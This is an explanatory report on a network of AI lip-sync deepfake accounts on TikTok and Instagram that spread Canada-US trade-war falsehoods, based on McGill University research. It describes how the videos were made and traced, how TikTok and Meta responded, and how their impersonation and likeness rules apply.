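# How TikTok and Meta acted on the trade-war deepfake accounts identified at McGill

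## The deepfake network and the McGill report that exposed it

Between August and November 2026, at least 293 accounts on TikTok and Instagram posted videos about Canadian politics, mainly about the trade war between Canada and the United States. Many of the videos made a real social media personality appear to say things they had not said. Someone had laid an AI-generated voice over footage the person had posted earlier and used AI to redraw the lips to match. Researchers at McGill University in Montreal exposed the network on 12 November. A day later TikTok said it had taken down accounts associated with the network, according to CTV News' *TikTok says it has taken down deepfake videos spreading trade falsehoods* (2026). Meta, which owns Instagram, appears to have made no public statement.

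A deepfake is a video, image or recording that AI has made or altered so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The network relied on lip-sync deepfakes, which keep real footage of a person and change only the mouth to match a new voice track. The faces in its videos belonged to real creators, meaning people who post videos to a following. A synthetic avatar, by contrast, is a speaker generated entirely by AI, without footage of a real person.

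Steel and seven co-authors set out the findings in *Stolen Faces* (2026). They worked through the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a collaboration between McGill and the University of Toronto that has tracked how information circulates in Canada since 2019 and publishes through McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. Its researchers collect publicly visible data from platforms without asking the companies' permission, a practice they call "unpermissioned research". They argue that platforms have little incentive to let outsiders study them, and that the most important questions would go unanswered if every study needed consent. With this method, researchers can count posts and plays and read public account details, but they cannot see login addresses, device records or payments.

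### Size and growth

The researchers collected data from 7 August to 4 November 2026. In that period, the 293 accounts, 257 on TikTok and 36 on Instagram, posted 3,201 videos that were played 22.1 million times. TikTok accounted for 82 per cent of the plays, about 18 million, and Instagram for the other 4 million. Instagram accounts averaged more plays, roughly 110,000 each, compared with 70,000 on TikTok.

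At the beginning, three active accounts posted a total of two videos a day. By the end, 157 accounts posted 108 a day. The operators expanded by adding accounts, and active accounts still averaged about two videos every three days. An operation built this way loses little when a platform removes any single account.

Steel and colleagues consider their totals a likely undercount because the network was still posting and expanding when they stopped collecting data. Every account was still active on 11 November, the day before they published. The number of viewers may be lower than the 22.1 million plays, because one person can play a video several times.

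### How a video was made

The researchers' main example begins with Ashley Hetherington, an American creator. On 17 June 2026 she posted a four-minute TikTok about dating as a Christian woman. On 25 October an Instagram account called "Raven" posted a reel (Instagram's name for a short video) in which Hetherington seemed to discuss Canada's job losses, US tariffs and Alberta's referendum. The reel can be broken down into its parts:

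1. The operators copied the first 21 seconds of Hetherington's TikTok and discarded her voice.
2. They supplied a new script. AI wrote many of the network's scripts.
3. An AI-generated voice read the script aloud, which gave a soundtrack of 200 seconds.
4. To fill that time, they played the 21 seconds forward, then backward, then forward again, for nine or ten passes. Reversing the footage avoids a visible jump, since each pass starts on the frame where the last one stopped.
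5. An AI tool redrew Hetherington's lips and lower face to fit the new voice. The picture repeats but the speech does not, so the mouth has to be different on every pass.

These deepfakes require very little footage. Twenty-one seconds of a person facing the camera yielded more than three minutes of political commentary. Operators can also reuse a clip with new scripts. Another Instagram account posted six reels with six different scripts, all made from a single clip of the creator Andrei Jikh.

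To check that the reel came from Hetherington's TikTok, the researchers lined up the two videos and compared them pixel by pixel. They measured how closely the pixels' brightness or colour values rose and fell together, with a correlation of 1 meaning an identical match. Across the 21 copied seconds, the median correlation was 0.90 for Hetherington's hair and 0.84 for her eyes, but only 0.61 for her mouth.

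The correlations for hair and eyes are strong evidence of a common source. If Hetherington had recorded a second video, even in the same room and clothes, her head would not have made the same movements at the same moments for 21 seconds. A synthetic avatar modelled on her would be unlikely to do so either. The values probably fall short of 1 because platforms compress each upload again, which changes fine detail. The lower correlation at the mouth shows that someone altered the picture there. It is still well above zero, as expected when new lips are placed on the same face in the same light. The software cannot be identified from these correlations. The case for AI rests on them and on the mouth moving in time with a voice that is not Hetherington's.

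One likely reason for using real faces, when avatars are easy to generate, is that platforms have more trouble recognising real footage as AI. CityNews' *Network of deepfake videos spreading 'politically divisive' falsehoods in Canada* (2026), a Canadian Press story by Anja Karadeglija, attributes this explanation to the researchers, and TikTok had put an AI label on only 4 per cent of the videos built on creators' footage. Viewers also seem to have had trouble recognising the fakes. Only 6.3 per cent of commenters called a video inauthentic or propaganda, while about one in ten addressed the narrator as a real person, with thanks, praise or advice to check the facts. These shares are only a rough guide to how many viewers were fooled, because commenters are a small, self-selected part of any audience and people who spot a fake may scroll past.

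### How the researchers traced the accounts

Steel and colleagues traced the video format, titles, captions and typing errors in Raven's reel across Instagram and TikTok until they had 293 accounts. Typing errors are especially useful for this because many unrelated people may write a similar headline about tariffs on the same day, but they are unlikely to misspell the same word in the same place. A repeated error suggests that the accounts are pasting from one text.

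Members of the same group had used a related method a few months earlier. In *Slopaganda*, Ross, Steel and colleagues (2026) investigated YouTube channels that promoted Alberta's secession from Canada and annexation by the United States. They searched YouTube for the video titles of one known channel and found more than 1,000 channels. A strict test of textual similarity narrowed these to 35 with near-identical titles. The researchers then reviewed the 35 by hand and kept 20, dropping any that were plausibly authentic or did not focus specifically on secession.

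Tracing of this kind finds accounts that resemble the ones already known, so it would miss a second set that the same operator ran with different templates. That is another reason to treat 293 as a minimum. It can also mistake separate groups for one, because spammers copy one another's successful posts and two groups may use the same stolen captions. Shared text is therefore better evidence of a common template than of a common owner. The number of active accounts rose from three to 157 in three months while output per account stayed almost constant. This fits a single operation better than many imitators, though it does not prove that one operator ran all the accounts.

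### Whom the videos reached, and when

Canada was the subject of 84 per cent of the videos. Videos about the trade war, which the researchers defined to include tariffs, trade talks, boycotts and the economic fallout, drew 71 per cent of all views. The most-watched videos the researchers checked contained clear falsehoods, including an invented "48-hour ultimatum" from President Donald Trump. According to CityNews, the accounts took both sides of the trade dispute, and narrators presented themselves as Canadian in some videos and American in others.

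Most of the network's TikTok followers had accounts registered in Canada (16,055) or the United States (14,467). The United States has about eight times as many people, so the Canadian following was around nine times as large relative to population. Together with the videos' subject matter, this is good evidence that Canadians were the intended audience. The operators may have been aiming at North America in general and attracted Canadians because the stories were about Canada, but operators with no interest in Canada would be unlikely to devote five out of every six videos to it.

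The accounts also had few followers. If most of the TikTok followers came from the two countries, the total was below about 61,000, an average of fewer than 240 per account. Yet the videos averaged about 6,900 plays each across the two platforms. Most of the plays must have come from people who did not follow the accounts, so the operators did not need to build a following first. These viewers probably found the videos through the platforms' recommendation systems, which pick videos for each user's feed.

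The network started during tense trade talks and a series of votes: Quebec's provincial election, Alberta's referendum on 19 October, British Columbia's election and the US midterms. Similar fakes used the face of Cole Bennett, a 29-year-old creator who comments on Alberta, Canada and the United States. In *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers' faces to spread political disinformation* (Serapio, 2026), Bennett said that followers had begun sending him the videos in October, while he was posting about the referendum. The videos paired his face with an AI voice saying things he had not said. He said fakes like these were appearing in people's feeds as they looked for information before the vote. It is not clear whether the operators of the 293 accounts made the fakes of Bennett or someone else was using the same technique.

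It is uncertain how much the votes mattered to the operators. Four votes were scheduled that autumn, so almost any political account started in August would have overlapped with some of them, and the trade war drew far more views than everything else combined. Raven's reel about the referendum appeared six days after Albertans voted, too late to change the result. In an earlier report on the referendum, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) found no evidence of a covert campaign by the United States or Russia to influence opinion on secession, but it did record a sharp rise in open American engagement with the question in late August, amid the trade war. Operators who wanted attention had good reason to choose these subjects whether or not they cared how anyone voted.

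### Who was behind it

Steel and colleagues do not name an operator. Their firmest conclusion is that the network was "almost certainly" run from outside North America, because the hours at which the operators posted videos and registered accounts did not fit North American time zones. Accounts that aren't fully automated go quiet while their operators sleep, and activity on this network fell off during the night in East and Southeast Asia. Someone in Toronto could in principle have faked the pattern with scheduling software, but they would have had to disguise the registration times as well as the posting times, across hundreds of accounts, for little obvious benefit.

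The same evidence is much weaker at picking out a country. China shares its clock with the Philippines, Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan, while Vietnam and Thailand are an hour behind and Japan and South Korea an hour ahead. A dip in activity at night cannot separate them. (Serapio's story for CTV gives the region as "east or south Asia"; the researchers wrote East and Southeast Asia, which leaves out India and its neighbours.)

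Some of the accounts had Chinese-language settings or were registered in China. Instagram, for instance, labels Raven as based there. The researchers call these details "the only lead we have on a country", and they can't be much more than a lead. Anyone can change a language setting, and a Chinese registration might belong to someone who sold the account. Ross and colleagues note that inauthentic operations frequently buy existing accounts and rebrand them, since platforms often judge an account's trustworthiness by its age. Even an operator who did work from China could be a private business or a freelancer with no link to the state. The content doesn't help settle whether a state was involved, because CityNews reports that the accounts did not push any foreign government's narratives.

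The motive is just as unclear. The accounts in *Stolen Faces* had no visible way of making money, which is usually given as the motive for mass-produced political video. By contrast, a network of 340 Facebook pages that the Observatory had described in June 2026 earned revenue from AI-generated fake news. The researchers suggest that the operators may have been building audiences to use later, testing a tool or service, or working for someone who was paying to influence Canadians.

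None of the three explanations fits perfectly. Operators growing an audience for later use would want followers, and these accounts had few, although most were only weeks old. A test would explain why the network gave the same person contradictory scripts, since someone trying out a production system cares whether people watch the videos, not what the videos argue. Paid influence is harder to reconcile with taking both sides, unless the client wanted Canadians to quarrel regardless of who won. *Slopaganda* also reached no conclusion about origin or intent, and noted that only YouTube had the data needed to establish where the channels' viewers were. TikTok and Meta hold the login, device and payment records that might identify an operator of this network.

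## What the platforms removed, and how quickly

TikTok had removed accounts linked to the network by the late morning of 13 November 2026, a day after the McGill report came out. It is unclear how many of the 257 TikTok accounts it removed. There is no public confirmation that Meta removed any of the 36 Instagram accounts.

| Date (2026, Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 July | TikTok announces a test of tools to detect AI-generated political spam |
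| 7 August | First recorded posts by the network |
| 25 October | Raven posts the reel made from Ashley Hetherington's footage |
| 4 November | The researchers stop collecting data, with about 100 new videos appearing each day |
| 11 November | All 293 accounts are still active |
| 12 November, 2:11 p.m. | CityNews posts a story about the McGill report |
| 13 November, 11:33 a.m. | CTV News carries TikTok's statement |
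| 20 November | TikTok launches a tool that helps public figures find deepfakes of themselves |

TikTok issued its statement about a day after the report, but 98 days after the network's first recorded post.

### Removing a video, an account or a network

When a platform deletes a video, the account stays open and can post again. A ban takes down everything the account has posted, but the operator can keep posting from another account. To remove a whole network, the platform has to find every account the operator runs, including any that outsiders have missed, and make it hard for the operator to come back. That search depends on private records of logins and devices, so only the platform can do it properly.

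Banning accounts removes far more than deleting individual videos when a network spreads its material as widely as this one did. Its most popular story was an invented "48-hour ultimatum" from Donald Trump, to which Prime Minister Mark Carney had supposedly responded by cancelling $8 billion in US defence contracts. According to CityNews, the story appeared in 161 videos on 129 accounts and drew 5.1 million plays. Deleting one of those videos would have left 160 online. Banning all 129 accounts would have removed every copy, but the network's other 164 accounts would have kept posting.

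Platforms have used several of these measures after outside reports. Indicator, a publication that investigates deception online, lists the actions platforms took after its stories. TikTok removed 41 deepfakes mocking the deaths of well-known people, including Kobe Bryant, and labelled others as AI-made. Meta, TikTok and YouTube removed 19 accounts on which AI-generated doctors gave dubious health advice. YouTube banned six channels for deceptive AI videos about courts and policing, and stopped four more from earning money. The list includes only cases where platforms acted, so we can't use it to estimate how often they ignore reports.

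### What TikTok did

TikTok more likely removed whole accounts than individual videos. The CTV News headline refers to deepfake videos, while the summary beneath it refers to accounts "associated with a network". Both are accurate only if TikTok removed the accounts, which would also remove their videos.

The phrase "accounts associated with a network" could cover ten accounts or all 257. It could even cover more, because TikTok can see connections that the researchers can't. It is also unclear which of its rules TikTok applied.

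TikTok has given separate figures for videos and accounts on other occasions. In October 2026 it reported removing more than 45,000 videos that broke its election rules before Israel's vote and 1,431 accounts that impersonated Israeli candidates and officials, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *TikTok removes 45,000 videos in crackdown on pro-Iran election interference* (2026). Those figures covered four months, and a company responding overnight may not have a final count. But a comparable figure for the trade-war network would show roughly how much of it TikTok had removed.

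Outsiders could also find out by looking up the accounts one at a time. The McGill researchers have the list, but nobody appears to have published such a check. There is a precedent from March 2025, when Little (2025), writing for the American watchdog Media Matters, described a group of accounts that sold wellness products in *Scammers seem to be using deepfake and AI-generated influencers on TikTok*. Six days later she added a note that all the accounts in her article appeared to be gone.

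Checking whether an account is still online would leave some doubt about whether the platform removed it, because its operator can also delete or rename it. The New York Times ran into this problem when it tracked at least 304 TikTok accounts that shared AI-generated pro-Trump videos. The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026) reports that some of them later "disappeared", a word that leaves open whether TikTok removed them.

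The timing of the removal is easier to pin down than its extent. CTV carried TikTok's statement 21 hours and 22 minutes after CityNews posted its story. All the accounts were active on 11 November, so TikTok acted at some point between then and the following Friday morning, a window of two and a half days at most. ("Active" probably means that the accounts were still online, since only 157 of the 293 were posting when data collection ended.)

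It is not clear whether Steel and colleagues alerted either company before they published. If TikTok had received the list a week before publication, it would have taken about eight days to respond, not one. The accounts stayed up until 11 November, which suggests that TikTok either had no warning or had not yet acted on one.

### What is known about Meta

The CityNews story, last updated at 4:29 p.m. on 12 November, included no comment from Meta or TikTok. Meta appears not to have commented publicly since then. It could have acted on the Instagram accounts without announcing it, but there is no evidence that it did.

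Instagram had 12 per cent of the network's accounts but 18 per cent of its plays, or about 4 million. If TikTok removed all of the network's TikTok accounts and Meta removed none, the operators would have lost the accounts that drew about 18.1 million plays and kept the Instagram accounts, which averaged more plays each.

The surviving accounts could still produce a steady flow of videos. Across the network, 54 per cent of accounts were posting when data collection ended, averaging 0.7 videos a day each. If the Instagram accounts followed the same pattern, about 19 of the 36 would be posting 13 videos a day between them. This is only an estimate, but the account that reused Andrei Jikh's footage posted at close to the average rate, with six reels between 23 and 30 October.

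The operators could also use Instagram to store finished reels and copy them to new TikTok accounts. TikTok can ban those accounts but cannot remove the originals from Instagram, so a takedown on one platform is less effective than it looks when the same operators use two.

### How earlier cases turned out

In the closest earlier case, the BBC and Riddance, a publication about AI, reported in March 2026 on TikTok and Instagram accounts that featured sexualised, AI-generated Black women. According to AfroTech, 60 of the accounts, most of them on Instagram, linked to sexually explicit paid content on other sites. Some of the AI-generated women were based on videos of real women, including the model Riya Ulan.

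Ulan told the BBC that she had reported the accounts on both platforms. Firstpost's *TikTok bans accounts using AI-manipulated videos of social media users* reports that TikTok banned accounts, while Meta said it was investigating. Firstpost also reports that several accounts had already been banned, but does not make clear whether Meta had banned any of them. AfroTech later reported that many of the accounts were gone.

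TikTok's action was clearer than Meta's in both the BBC and McGill cases. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Meta has acted on outside reports before, as it did with some of the AI-generated doctors on Indicator's list. The BBC case shows that fakes can still be online when a journalist calls, even after the person they depict has reported them.

In a similar case, accounts on TikTok and Instagram used deepfakes of real doctors and academics to sell supplements, according to *Revealed*, an investigation by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. One fake used footage of Professor Taylor-Robinson, a British public health academic, before a parliamentary committee and made him appear to talk about the menopause, which is not his field. TikTok did not remove the videos at first.

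TikTok may act on research reports because they provide better evidence than user complaints, or because they create public pressure. A moderator who receives a complaint about one video sees a person talking to a camera, and may have no original to compare it with. A research report supplies the original, the copies and the pattern across hundreds of accounts. These cases don't show whether the evidence or the publicity made the difference.

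Platforms seem to have responded less to other networks reported by the Media Ecosystem Observatory and its partners. In April 2026 Ross and colleagues described 20 YouTube channels that promoted Alberta's secession, and YouTube appears to have announced no action against them. The year before, it had removed AI-generated news channels that spread separatist stories and claims of election fraud in Canada, after they had reached millions of people. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) reported on those channels in July 2025.

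The 340 Facebook pages exposed in June 2026 were a much larger operation than the trade-war network. *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026) counted 355,296 posts from the pages since 2025. On the busiest day, 4 May 2026, they published 3,919 posts, about 36 times the trade-war network's daily output at its height. The researchers checked 5,894 posts from pages aimed at Canadians and judged 54 per cent false or unsupported. Meta does not appear to have announced a takedown of the pages.

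Removal would probably have hurt the Facebook operators more than it hurt the people behind the trade-war videos on TikTok. The median Facebook page had 11,000 followers, an audience that takes time to rebuild, whereas the TikTok accounts averaged fewer than 240 followers and relied on recommendations to reach viewers.

The Facebook pages were also vulnerable to losing advertising income. According to a Canadian Press story in L'Écho de Laval, they sent readers to websites that sold ads through automated systems, including Google's, and Canadian public bodies and companies unknowingly paid for some of those ads. Advertisers could cut off that money even if Meta did nothing. The trade-war network had no visible income, so removal by the platforms is the main way to stop it.

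### The case that TikTok responded promptly

A day is quick for these cases. The wellness accounts took up to six days to disappear, and TikTok initially did not remove the deepfakes of Taylor-Robinson.

TikTok also had reason to check the accounts before banning them, because people unconnected to an operation may copy or repost its videos with the same titles and captions. Ross and colleagues had to discard most of the YouTube channels their first title search found. Reviewing up to 257 accounts in a day is a reasonable pace if TikTok looked at each one.

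Speed was especially important by November because the network had grown so much. It was posting 100 videos a day with an average of 6,900 plays each, so every day of posting would eventually add about 690,000 plays. If TikTok had taken six days instead of one, the network would have posted about 500 more videos across the two platforms and received nearly 3 million more plays on TikTok.

All of this assumes TikTok removed most of the accounts. If it removed only a few dozen, the quick statement would have done little to reduce the number of videos people saw.

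### The case that the takedown came too late

By 4 November, the network's TikTok videos already had about 18.1 million plays. Removing the videos can prevent further views, but it can't reach people who have watched them.

The network also kept posting between the end of data collection and the report. At about 100 videos a day, it would have added some 800 between 4 and 12 November. If those videos matched the earlier average, they would eventually collect about 5.5 million plays. This estimate may be high because the ultimatum story, which accounted for 5 per cent of the videos and 23 per cent of the plays, raised the average. Without another success on that scale, 800 videos would collect closer to 4.5 million.

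If both platforms had removed the accounts in early October, most of the network's videos would never have appeared, unless the operators had quickly replaced the accounts. The network posted two videos a day at the start and 108 a day at the end, for a total of 3,201. A steady rise would have produced nearly 5,000, so growth must have been slow at first and steep later. A smooth curve that fits all three figures puts roughly two-thirds of the videos in the last 30 days.

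TikTok's statement came 25 days after Alberta's referendum and ten days after the US midterms. By then, anyone who had watched the videos while deciding how to vote had already voted, but removal still had some value because the trade war continued.

TikTok knew about the general problem before the network appeared. *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (Southern, 2026) reports that on 14 July, 24 days before the network's first recorded post, the company said it would test ways to detect accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, finance and medicine. The New York Times had published its count of more than 300 pro-Trump accounts in April. But TikTok had only announced a test, and the trade-war accounts may have been poor targets for it because each active account posted only about two videos every three days, a rate more like a casual user's than a spammer's.

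The accounts were easier to spot as a group. More than a hundred of them told the same invented story about Trump, and the researchers traced the wider network using only public information. If they started with Raven's reel of 25 October, they finished within 18 days. TikTok had the same public information and its own private records, so it could have found the network by late October, and probably somewhat earlier.

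Some users had noticed fakes of this kind by then. Cole Bennett told Serapio that followers had alerted him to them. It is not known whether Bennett or his followers reported the videos to TikTok, so this is weak evidence that TikTok missed a warning.

The 98-day figure overstates TikTok's failure in one respect. Hardly any detection system would have found the network's few early posts among the enormous number of videos there, and so small a network would have done little harm. A fairer starting point is some time in October, when the network was large enough to notice and growing fast, which would put the delay at several weeks.

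The count of 293 may also leave out accounts that TikTok had already banned, because the researchers could find only accounts that were still online when they searched. If TikTok had banned some of the operators' accounts in September, the operators might have kept adding new ones partly to replace them. There is no evidence that this happened, but the survival of all 293 accounts until 11 November does not prove that TikTok did nothing before then.

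The available evidence suggests that TikTok responded well once outsiders had described the network, but did badly at finding it on its own. The failure to find it mattered more, because most of the known plays came before anyone had published anything about the network.

A week after its statement, TikTok introduced a tool that may help with earlier detection. CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026) says it lets politicians and accounts with many followers find and report AI-generated content that uses their image without consent. Bennett, who has hundreds of thousands of followers, might well qualify. The tool could suit lip-sync deepfakes, in which most of the face is real and therefore easy to match. But creators with small followings would not have access, and those with access would have to find and report the fakes themselves. Nothing indicates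 that TikTok built the tool in response to the McGill report, and a global launch eight days later suggests that work on it began well before.

### Whether removed accounts come back

The most relevant study of whether takedowns last is *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites* (Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues, 2025), which followed a network of Facebook pages that advertised false and deepfaked political content to Canadians during the 2025 federal election. Meta had removed 41 per cent of the fraudulent pages the researchers had identified by the morning of 24 April, and 55 per cent by the end of that day. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, which published the study, found that removed material often returned in a similar form, including slightly altered deepfakes of Mark Carney.

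A platform can block a deleted video most easily when someone uploads the same file again, so small changes help uploaders avoid the block. A new voice, a different crop or a few extra seconds produces a different file. The trade-war operators made such changes routinely, since every new script required a new soundtrack and new lip movements.

TikTok could also compare new uploads with known clips, much as the McGill researchers compared Raven's reel with Hetherington's video, but ignore the redrawn lower face. That would catch new videos made from footage it has already seen, though the operators could easily respond by stealing new clips.

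In the 2025 scams, several of the websites behind the Facebook advertisements also showed fake news only to visitors with Canadian internet addresses, while visitors from the United States, France or Mexico saw harmless pages. A moderator outside Canada could follow a link and find nothing wrong, which may help explain why so many of the pages stayed up. Any moderator could apparently watch the trade-war videos, so Meta and TikTok would have had less trouble seeing what those accounts were posting.

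The operators put 293 accounts into use over about 90 days, or slightly more than three a day. At that average pace, they could replace 257 TikTok accounts in about 80 days. They might do it much faster if they bought existing accounts in bulk, or more slowly if TikTok blocked their devices as well as their accounts. The old accounts had so few followers that new ones would start from almost the same position.

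Removing an account also doesn't remove copies of its videos on other platforms. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found 73 TikTok accounts that used deepfakes to attack the British government. In one video, Prime Minister Keir Starmer appeared to announce a national curfew. The video gained 430,000 views on TikTok and spread to other platforms, including X, where a single post gained 760,000.

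A false story can outlast the video that started it. In June 2025, a deepfake of Carney announcing new rules for cars began on TikTok and reached millions of people there and on X. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) reports that the video carried an AI label, that fact-checkers debunked it and that it eventually came down. Prominent accounts kept repeating its claims. The same could happen with the trade-war network's ultimatum story, because people who believed it can repeat it without sharing the video.

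There are no public reports that the trade-war network has returned to TikTok, but nobody appears to have published a search for it. The researchers could look for new accounts with the same captions and spelling mistakes, although operators who had read the report would know to change them.

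## Impersonation rules and the use of a real person's face

An impersonation rule prohibits an account from posing as someone else, while a likeness rule protects a person's recognisable face or voice, whatever the account calls itself. Both are relevant to the network's videos because an account such as Raven showed Ashley Hetherington's face without using her name.

A video like Raven's breaks TikTok's likeness rule on almost any reading, but TikTok's impersonation rule fits it poorly. Meta's impersonation rule is broader and appears to cover using someone's face without permission, even if their name isn't used.

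### TikTok's wording

TikTok sets out both rules in its Community Guidelines. The version that took effect on 13 September 2025 appears in TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with California's attorney general. The guidelines define impersonation as "pretending to be someone else", but exempt accounts whose display name makes clear they are fan or parody accounts. They also ban pretending to be a fake person or organisation to mislead people.

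TikTok can ban an account that breaks either rule. It may also ban other accounts the user creates, or restrict the original account, for instance by keeping its videos out of the For You feed, the stream of recommended videos that most users see first.

The likeness rule comes under AI-generated and edited media. TikTok defines a likeness as "a recognizable image, video, or audio representation of a person", and the definition extends to body and gestures as well as face and voice. The protection depends on who the person is:

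- **Private figures** are all people under 18, and adults without a significant public role. Using their likeness without consent is against the rules.
- **Public figures** are adults with a significant public role, such as politicians, officials, business leaders and celebrities. TikTok does not require their consent, but it bans AI-generated or heavily edited media that misleads about a matter of public importance. Its examples include a public figure taking political stances or "commenting on public issues they haven't actually addressed", and a political endorsement that never happened.

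TikTok allows humour and art, such as spoofs and memes. Adding an AI label does not make a banned video acceptable. TikTok usually removes the video, issues a warning or suspends some of the account's features, and it bans accounts for repeated or severe breaches.

TikTok can also keep a realistic video out of the For You feed before it knows whether the video is fake, if the video might mislead people about a matter of public importance or harm a private figure. This power was well suited to limiting this network's reach, since most of its plays probably came from recommendations.

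These rules may have changed while the network was active. Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026) and ConductAtlas (2026), which track company policy changes, recorded a notice that new guidelines would take effect on 24 September 2026. The 2025 wording therefore covered the network's first seven weeks, but most of the videos probably came later.

TikTok probably still bans the use of private people's faces, because it kept the ban through earlier rewrites of its rules. An older version, *Integrity and Authenticity*, barred realistic AI media of any real private figure, with no exception for consent. The guidelines TikTok (2024) released in April let adults give permission. The examples about public figures are less certain to have stayed the same.

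### Meta's wording

Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation* standard applies to Instagram, Facebook and Threads. Under it, an account impersonates a person or organisation by "using their image(s), name, or likeness with the aim to deceive others" or by speaking in their voice without authorisation. Meta's example of the second is creating a page or profile, so "voice" probably means speaking on someone's behalf, not the sound of their speech.

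Meta also bans accounts that misrepresent their identity to mislead people, even if they don't impersonate anyone. It looks for signs such as a misleading biography or location, stock images, and repeated or significant changes to the name or age.

The standard has no written exception for parody or fan accounts. An exception is hardly necessary for impersonation by image, because the standard covers only images meant to deceive, which excludes obvious parody. For the same reason, a creator whose face appears without consent has no claim under the standard if the video is not meant to deceive.

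Meta can restrict or disable an account that breaks the standard. Meta's *Account Integrity* bases the penalty on the severity of the breach, the account's history and the risk to others. Meta disables accounts that keep breaking the rules despite warnings, or that pose severe safety risks. An operator with many new accounts could therefore receive a first warning on each one, unless Meta connected the accounts.

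### Public figures and private people

TikTok's likeness rule distinguishes between public and private people, but Meta's identity standard does not. Creators are hard to classify under TikTok's rule because TikTok's definition gives no follower count or other dividing line. A video maker with two million followers is plausibly a celebrity, and one with 3,000 is plausibly a private figure.

Whether Hetherington is a private or public figure makes little difference for the trade-war videos. If she is a private figure, the operators needed her consent, and nothing suggests that she agreed to the reel. Even if she is a public figure, the rules barred them from making her appear to take political positions she had never taken.

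Whether Hetherington is a public or private figure would matter much more if the operators had used her face for something trivial. A labelled deepfake of her recommending a film might be acceptable only if she is a public figure. A creator could therefore lose some protection by becoming famous.

TikTok is stricter about advertisements. Its advertising policy on *Misleading and false content* bars misuse of a public figure's likeness without permission, particularly in misleading contexts. There is no sign that the network paid to promote its videos, so this policy probably did not apply to them.

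### How the rules apply to four cases

The table shows the most natural reading of each company's wording, assuming that the same videos appeared on both platforms.

| Case | TikTok's impersonation rule | TikTok's likeness rule | Meta's identity standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Raven", with Hetherington's face but not her name | Doubtful, but the ban on fake people fits | Applies | Probably impersonation; otherwise a misleading identity |
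| Andrei Jikh, a finance creator, reading political scripts | Depends on how the account presents itself | Applies | Probably impersonation |
| Cole Bennett, a political commentator, with words that were not his | Depends on how the account presents itself | Applies, with some doubt about the wording if he is a public figure | Probably impersonation |
| A synthetic avatar that copies nobody | Does not apply, but the ban on fake people may | Does not apply | No impersonation, but possibly a misleading identity |

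Whether the Raven account impersonated Hetherington depends on what counts as pretending to be someone. Viewers who recognised Hetherington might have thought she was speaking, but everyone else saw a woman called Raven. TikTok could reasonably conclude that the account was pretending to be an invented person, not Hetherington, though that would still break its rules.

Raven was on Instagram, however, where Meta's wording lists image, name and likeness as alternatives. An account that uses a person's image to deceive people meets that description even if it doesn't use the person's name. Meta could argue that the account must still "impersonate" Hetherington, and that a persona called Raven does not. This narrower reading is possible, but under it the words "image" and "likeness" would have little effect whenever an account uses a different name.

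Some platforms take the narrower approach. YouTube's *Impersonation policy* mentions AI copies of a person's voice or likeness only where they make a channel appear to belong to that person or have their approval. A channel like Raven might fall outside that part of the policy.

Six political reels took their footage from a clip by Andrei Jikh, who normally talks about personal finance. His usual subject doesn't affect whether the account behind the reels impersonated him. If the account used his name or profile picture, it would be a clear case of impersonation on either platform. If it used another name, the same arguments apply as for Raven.

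TikTok's likeness rule bans misleading people about matters of public importance, which would cover an invented speech even if the finance creator had discussed its subject before. If he counts as a public figure, an operator could argue that he may well have discussed tariffs, so a video about them does not show him commenting on an issue he had never addressed. That argument is weak because TikTok offers that wording only as an example.

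Cole Bennett had spent about two years building his audience when followers alerted him to the fakes in October. "The words coming out of my mouth weren't my words," he told Serapio. Serapio calls these fakes the "latest incidents", which implies that people had misused Bennett's image before.

TikTok's example about issues a person has not addressed fits Bennett even less well than Jikh, because Bennett does comment on Alberta. A fake could give him the opposite view on a question he has discussed many times. The wider ban should still apply, and so should the specific ban on invented endorsements if the fake backed a side. If Bennett is a private figure, the lack of consent is enough for a violation.

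The fake of Bennett is also the hardest for a moderator to spot, because a political commentator discussing a referendum looks less out of place than a finance creator who suddenly starts talking about defence contracts. For the same reason, viewers are more likely to believe it, and it could do more damage to his reputation. It is not clear what the accounts called themselves or which platform they used, so whether they broke the impersonation rules remains an open question.

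An AI-generated face that belongs to nobody does not use a real person's likeness or impersonate anyone. The account may still break a rule if it presents the avatar as a real person, such as a worried mother in Calgary. TikTok bans fake people created to mislead, and Meta could treat the profile as a misleading identity. An account that openly describes its presenter as an AI character would break neither rule.

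It is unclear whether TikTok's definition, which requires a recognisable representation "of a person", covers an avatar that closely resembles a real person by accident. It is also difficult to show that an account with an invented face is meant to mislead if it gives no name, home town or other personal details. In such cases, the platforms would have to rely on the duty to label AI content or on their rules against fake networks.

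### What a creator can do

Anyone can report a video or account to TikTok for impersonation, not just the person it depicts. TikTok does not reveal who made the report, and that person can follow the outcome in the app. Meta invites anyone who sees a breach of its standards to report it, but its identity standard does not specify whether Meta gives more weight to a report from the victim.

This option works best when an account has copied a creator's name and profile picture, because a moderator can compare it with the real account. In 2025 Meta took down more than 20 million accounts that impersonated large creators, according to eWeek's *Meta Boosts Creator Protection on Facebook*, and impersonation reports involving those creators fell by 33 per cent. Fewer reports could mean fewer impersonators, but these figures are weak evidence about creators with small audiences or about accounts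 like Raven that avoid the victim's name.

On TikTok, a complaint about the use of a likeness is the closest match for the network's videos. The creator whose face was used can report that they never gave consent, which nobody can tell from the footage. TikTok's software removes videos automatically only when the breach is clear-cut, such as nudity. An AI-edited video of a private person talking about tariffs could be acceptable if that person had agreed to it.

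TikTok also takes privacy complaints, but its privacy rule mainly concerns personal information that could lead to stalking, identity theft or fraud, so it is poorly suited to complaints about a clip that a creator has already posted publicly. On Instagram, a creator who complains about the use of their likeness under the identity standard would have to show both deception and a lack of consent.

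A creator who filmed a video usually owns its copyright. A copyright claim avoids most of the difficulties with the other rules, because it does not depend on whether the creator is famous, what the account calls itself or whether viewers believed the fake. Hetherington would need to show that her TikTok was the source of Raven's reel, and the McGill researchers' pixel comparison is strong evidence that it was.

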